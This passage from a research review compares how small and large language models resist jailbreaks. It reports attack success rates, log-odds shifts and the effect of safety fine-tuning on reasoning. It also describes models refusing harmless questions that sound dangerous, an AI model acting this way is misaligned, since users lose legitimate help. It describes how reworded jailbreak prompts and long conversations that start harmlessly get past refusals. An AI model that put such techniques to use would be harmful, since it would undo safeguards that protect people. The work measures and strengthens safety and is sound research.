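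General knowledge was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.71 between MMLU scores and success on direct requests. Models with higher scores also tended to be better at refusing, so skills and refusals don't appear to compete for capacity across these models. They could still compete within a single model, because a better-trained model can do better on both measures and still have lost some skill when it was trained to refuse.

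Models of the same size also behaved very differently depending on their training. MiniCPM-2B complied with 18.6% of direct requests after SFT and 45.7% after a further DPO stage. Wang, He and colleagues think the DPO data may have rewarded helpfulness without including enough refusals.

Comparisons within model families gave mixed results. A 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM chat model complied with 75.7% of direct requests, compared with 18.6% for the 12-billion-parameter version. But a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model complied with 12.9%, compared with 20% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

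Rounding the weights of Qwen2.5 models to fewer bits made jailbreaks slightly less successful. If the networks had barely had room for refusals, rounding should have destroyed some of them. This is only weak evidence that the refusals survived, since rounding may also have made the models less able to follow the jailbreaks.

### A similar shift at every size

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, covered a much wider range, with twelve models from half a billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 harmful requests in plain form and then the same requests inside published jailbreak prompts. These are the results for eight of the models:

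| Model | Parameters | Attack success, plain (%) | Attack success, reworded (%) | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8 | 70.8 | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8 | 51.2 | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8 | 12.6 | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0 | 65.6 | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6 | 53.8 | 2.28 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.79 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8 | 25.4 | 1.91 |
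| Mixtral | 47 billion | 6.0 | 41.0 | 2.39 |

Rewording raised attack success by 59 percentage points in the smallest Qwen model and by 11 in the largest. Most of this difference comes from the models' different attack success rates before rewording, so it is not good evidence that the small model's refusals are far more fragile.

The last column corrects for this by using log-odds. If attack success is p, the odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the shift is

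s = ln[p₂/(1 − p₂)] − ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)]

where p₁ is the rate for plain requests and p₂ is the rate after rewording. A shift of 2.5 multiplies the odds by e^2.5, or about 12.2. Suppose one model complies with 2% of plain requests and another with 30%:

- At 2%, the odds are 0.020. Multiplying by 12.2 gives 0.249, which is a rate of about 20%.
- At 30%, the odds are 0.429. Multiplying by 12.2 gives 5.22, which is a rate of about 84%.

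The same shift adds 18 points in one model and 54 in the other.

Across all twelve models, the shift ranged from 1.7 to 2.9, averaging 2.3 for the small models and 2.0 for the large ones. Even that gap may come from errors by the automated judge. If the judge missed a tenth of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the corrected averages would be 2.59 and 2.56.

The small models were already worse at refusing plain requests. In log-odds, the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models was 2.0 for plain requests and 2.8 for reworded ones. If a capacity shortage made refusals especially vulnerable to rewording, we might expect rewording to shift the log-odds of refusal consistently more in small models. But a capacity shortage could also make a model worse at refusing plain requests, so a similar shift at every size doesn't rule one out.

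The models also differed in ways other than size. Pal ran most of the small ones locally with weights rounded to 4 bits, and accessed the large ones through online services that may add their own filters. The models used different settings for choosing each token, and the larger ones tended to have newer or better safety training.

Two models broke the trend. After rewording, attacks succeeded less than half as often on Phi-3.5-mini as on the slightly smaller Llama model, while Mixtral, with 47 billion parameters, did much worse than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Mixtral uses only about 13 billion parameters for each token and is the oldest model in the study, so either its design or its safety training could be responsible. Pal notes that an earlier benchmark, HarmBench, found no effect of size within model families from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The advantage of larger models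 may therefore be strongest in comparisons that include very small ones.

Refusals may be less distinct inside a very small model. Pal measured the distance between a model's activations when it refused and when it complied, relative to the spread within each group. In Phi-3.5-mini, this distance fell from 6.78 for plain requests to 3.97 for reworded ones. In the half-billion-parameter Qwen model, it fell from 1.58 to 0.36, so the two groups almost merged. Crowded features or poor safety training could explain Qwen's smaller distances. The comparison can't separate these causes because it covers only two models, which differ in both size and training.

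### When a weak model looks safe or unsafe

An attack can fail because the model refuses a harmful request or because it is unable to carry the request out. In the study by Wang, He and colleagues, MobiLlama, which has half a billion parameters, complied with 52.9% of direct harmful requests. The rate fell to 1.4% when the attack was a long conversation that began harmlessly, because the model lost track of the conversation and gave irrelevant answers.

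Some answers that counted as harmful were of little use, because several weak models repeated vague phrases instead of giving usable instructions. Knowing more can make a model easier to attack, because it can follow an elaborate jailbreak. In models with higher MMLU scores, direct requests tended to succeed less often, but attacks through long conversations tended to succeed more often (correlation +0.54).

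Low capability can also make a model look less safe than it is. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on ordinary tasks. After training on multiple-choice science questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter. A widely used safety classifier labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, so models that had lost the ability to give a coherent answer appeared to have become less safe.

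This matters when comparing models of different sizes because small models give more confused answers. In the study by Pal, 31.1% of the smallest Qwen model's replies to reworded requests neither clearly refused nor clearly complied, compared with 1.4% for the largest. Even if the judge had wrongly counted every such reply as a successful attack, correcting the error would leave most of the size effect, with attack success averaging about 40% in the small models other than Phi-3.5-mini and about 16% in the large ones.

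Howe and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by testing only requests that a model had refused before the attack. Under attack, the smallest Qwen2.5-Instruct model still refused about 56% of them and the largest about 98%. The smallest model was less robust even on requests it could already refuse, so the size trend in that family doesn't come only from smaller models failing to recognise plain harmful requests.

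Suppose that after identical safety training, attacks succeed 40% of the time on a small model and 10% on a large one. The small model may have lacked spare capacity, but it may also have learned less from each example or understood the requests less well. Researchers can't tell from its attack success rate whether its mathematics or translation got worse. To test for displacement, they have to measure those skills as well as refusals, before and after safety training.

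### Safety and reasoning in the same models

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) measured both safety and reasoning in models of several sizes. This team is not the one that tested 59 small models. They fine-tuned every weight of five reasoning models on the same 1,000 safety examples, in which a model considers the relevant safety rules before answering. The results below are for the three smallest models. Safety is the average share of safe answers on four tests, and reasoning is the average score on five.

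| Model | Safety before (%) | Safety after (%) | Reasoning before (%) | Reasoning after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |

The smallest model's safety improved the most, and its reasoning declined about as much as the 8-billion-parameter model's. That decline is barely measurable. The whole drop in its average comes from AIME, which has only 30 questions, where it got two fewer right. Its average on the other four tests rose slightly, from 47.8% to 48.0%.

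The smallest model remained somewhat weaker against jailbreaks, answering safely 84.8% of the time on WildJailbreak, compared with 87.6% and 92.8% for the other two. But when Wang, He and colleagues ran their 12 tests on 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models, attacks succeeded on average 28.9% of the time without this kind of safety data and 6.7% of the time against the *STAR-1* version. A model this small can evidently become much safer while keeping most of its measured reasoning ability.

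Neither average in the table counts refusals of harmless requests, the clearest drawback Gupta and colleagues found in a smaller model. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) compared reasoning models from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and found that larger ones tended to refuse such requests less, both before and after further safety training. Before that training, the smallest model fully refused 18.0% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the two largest refused 4.8%. A high rate of wrong refusals in a small safety-trained model is therefore not all caused by that training.
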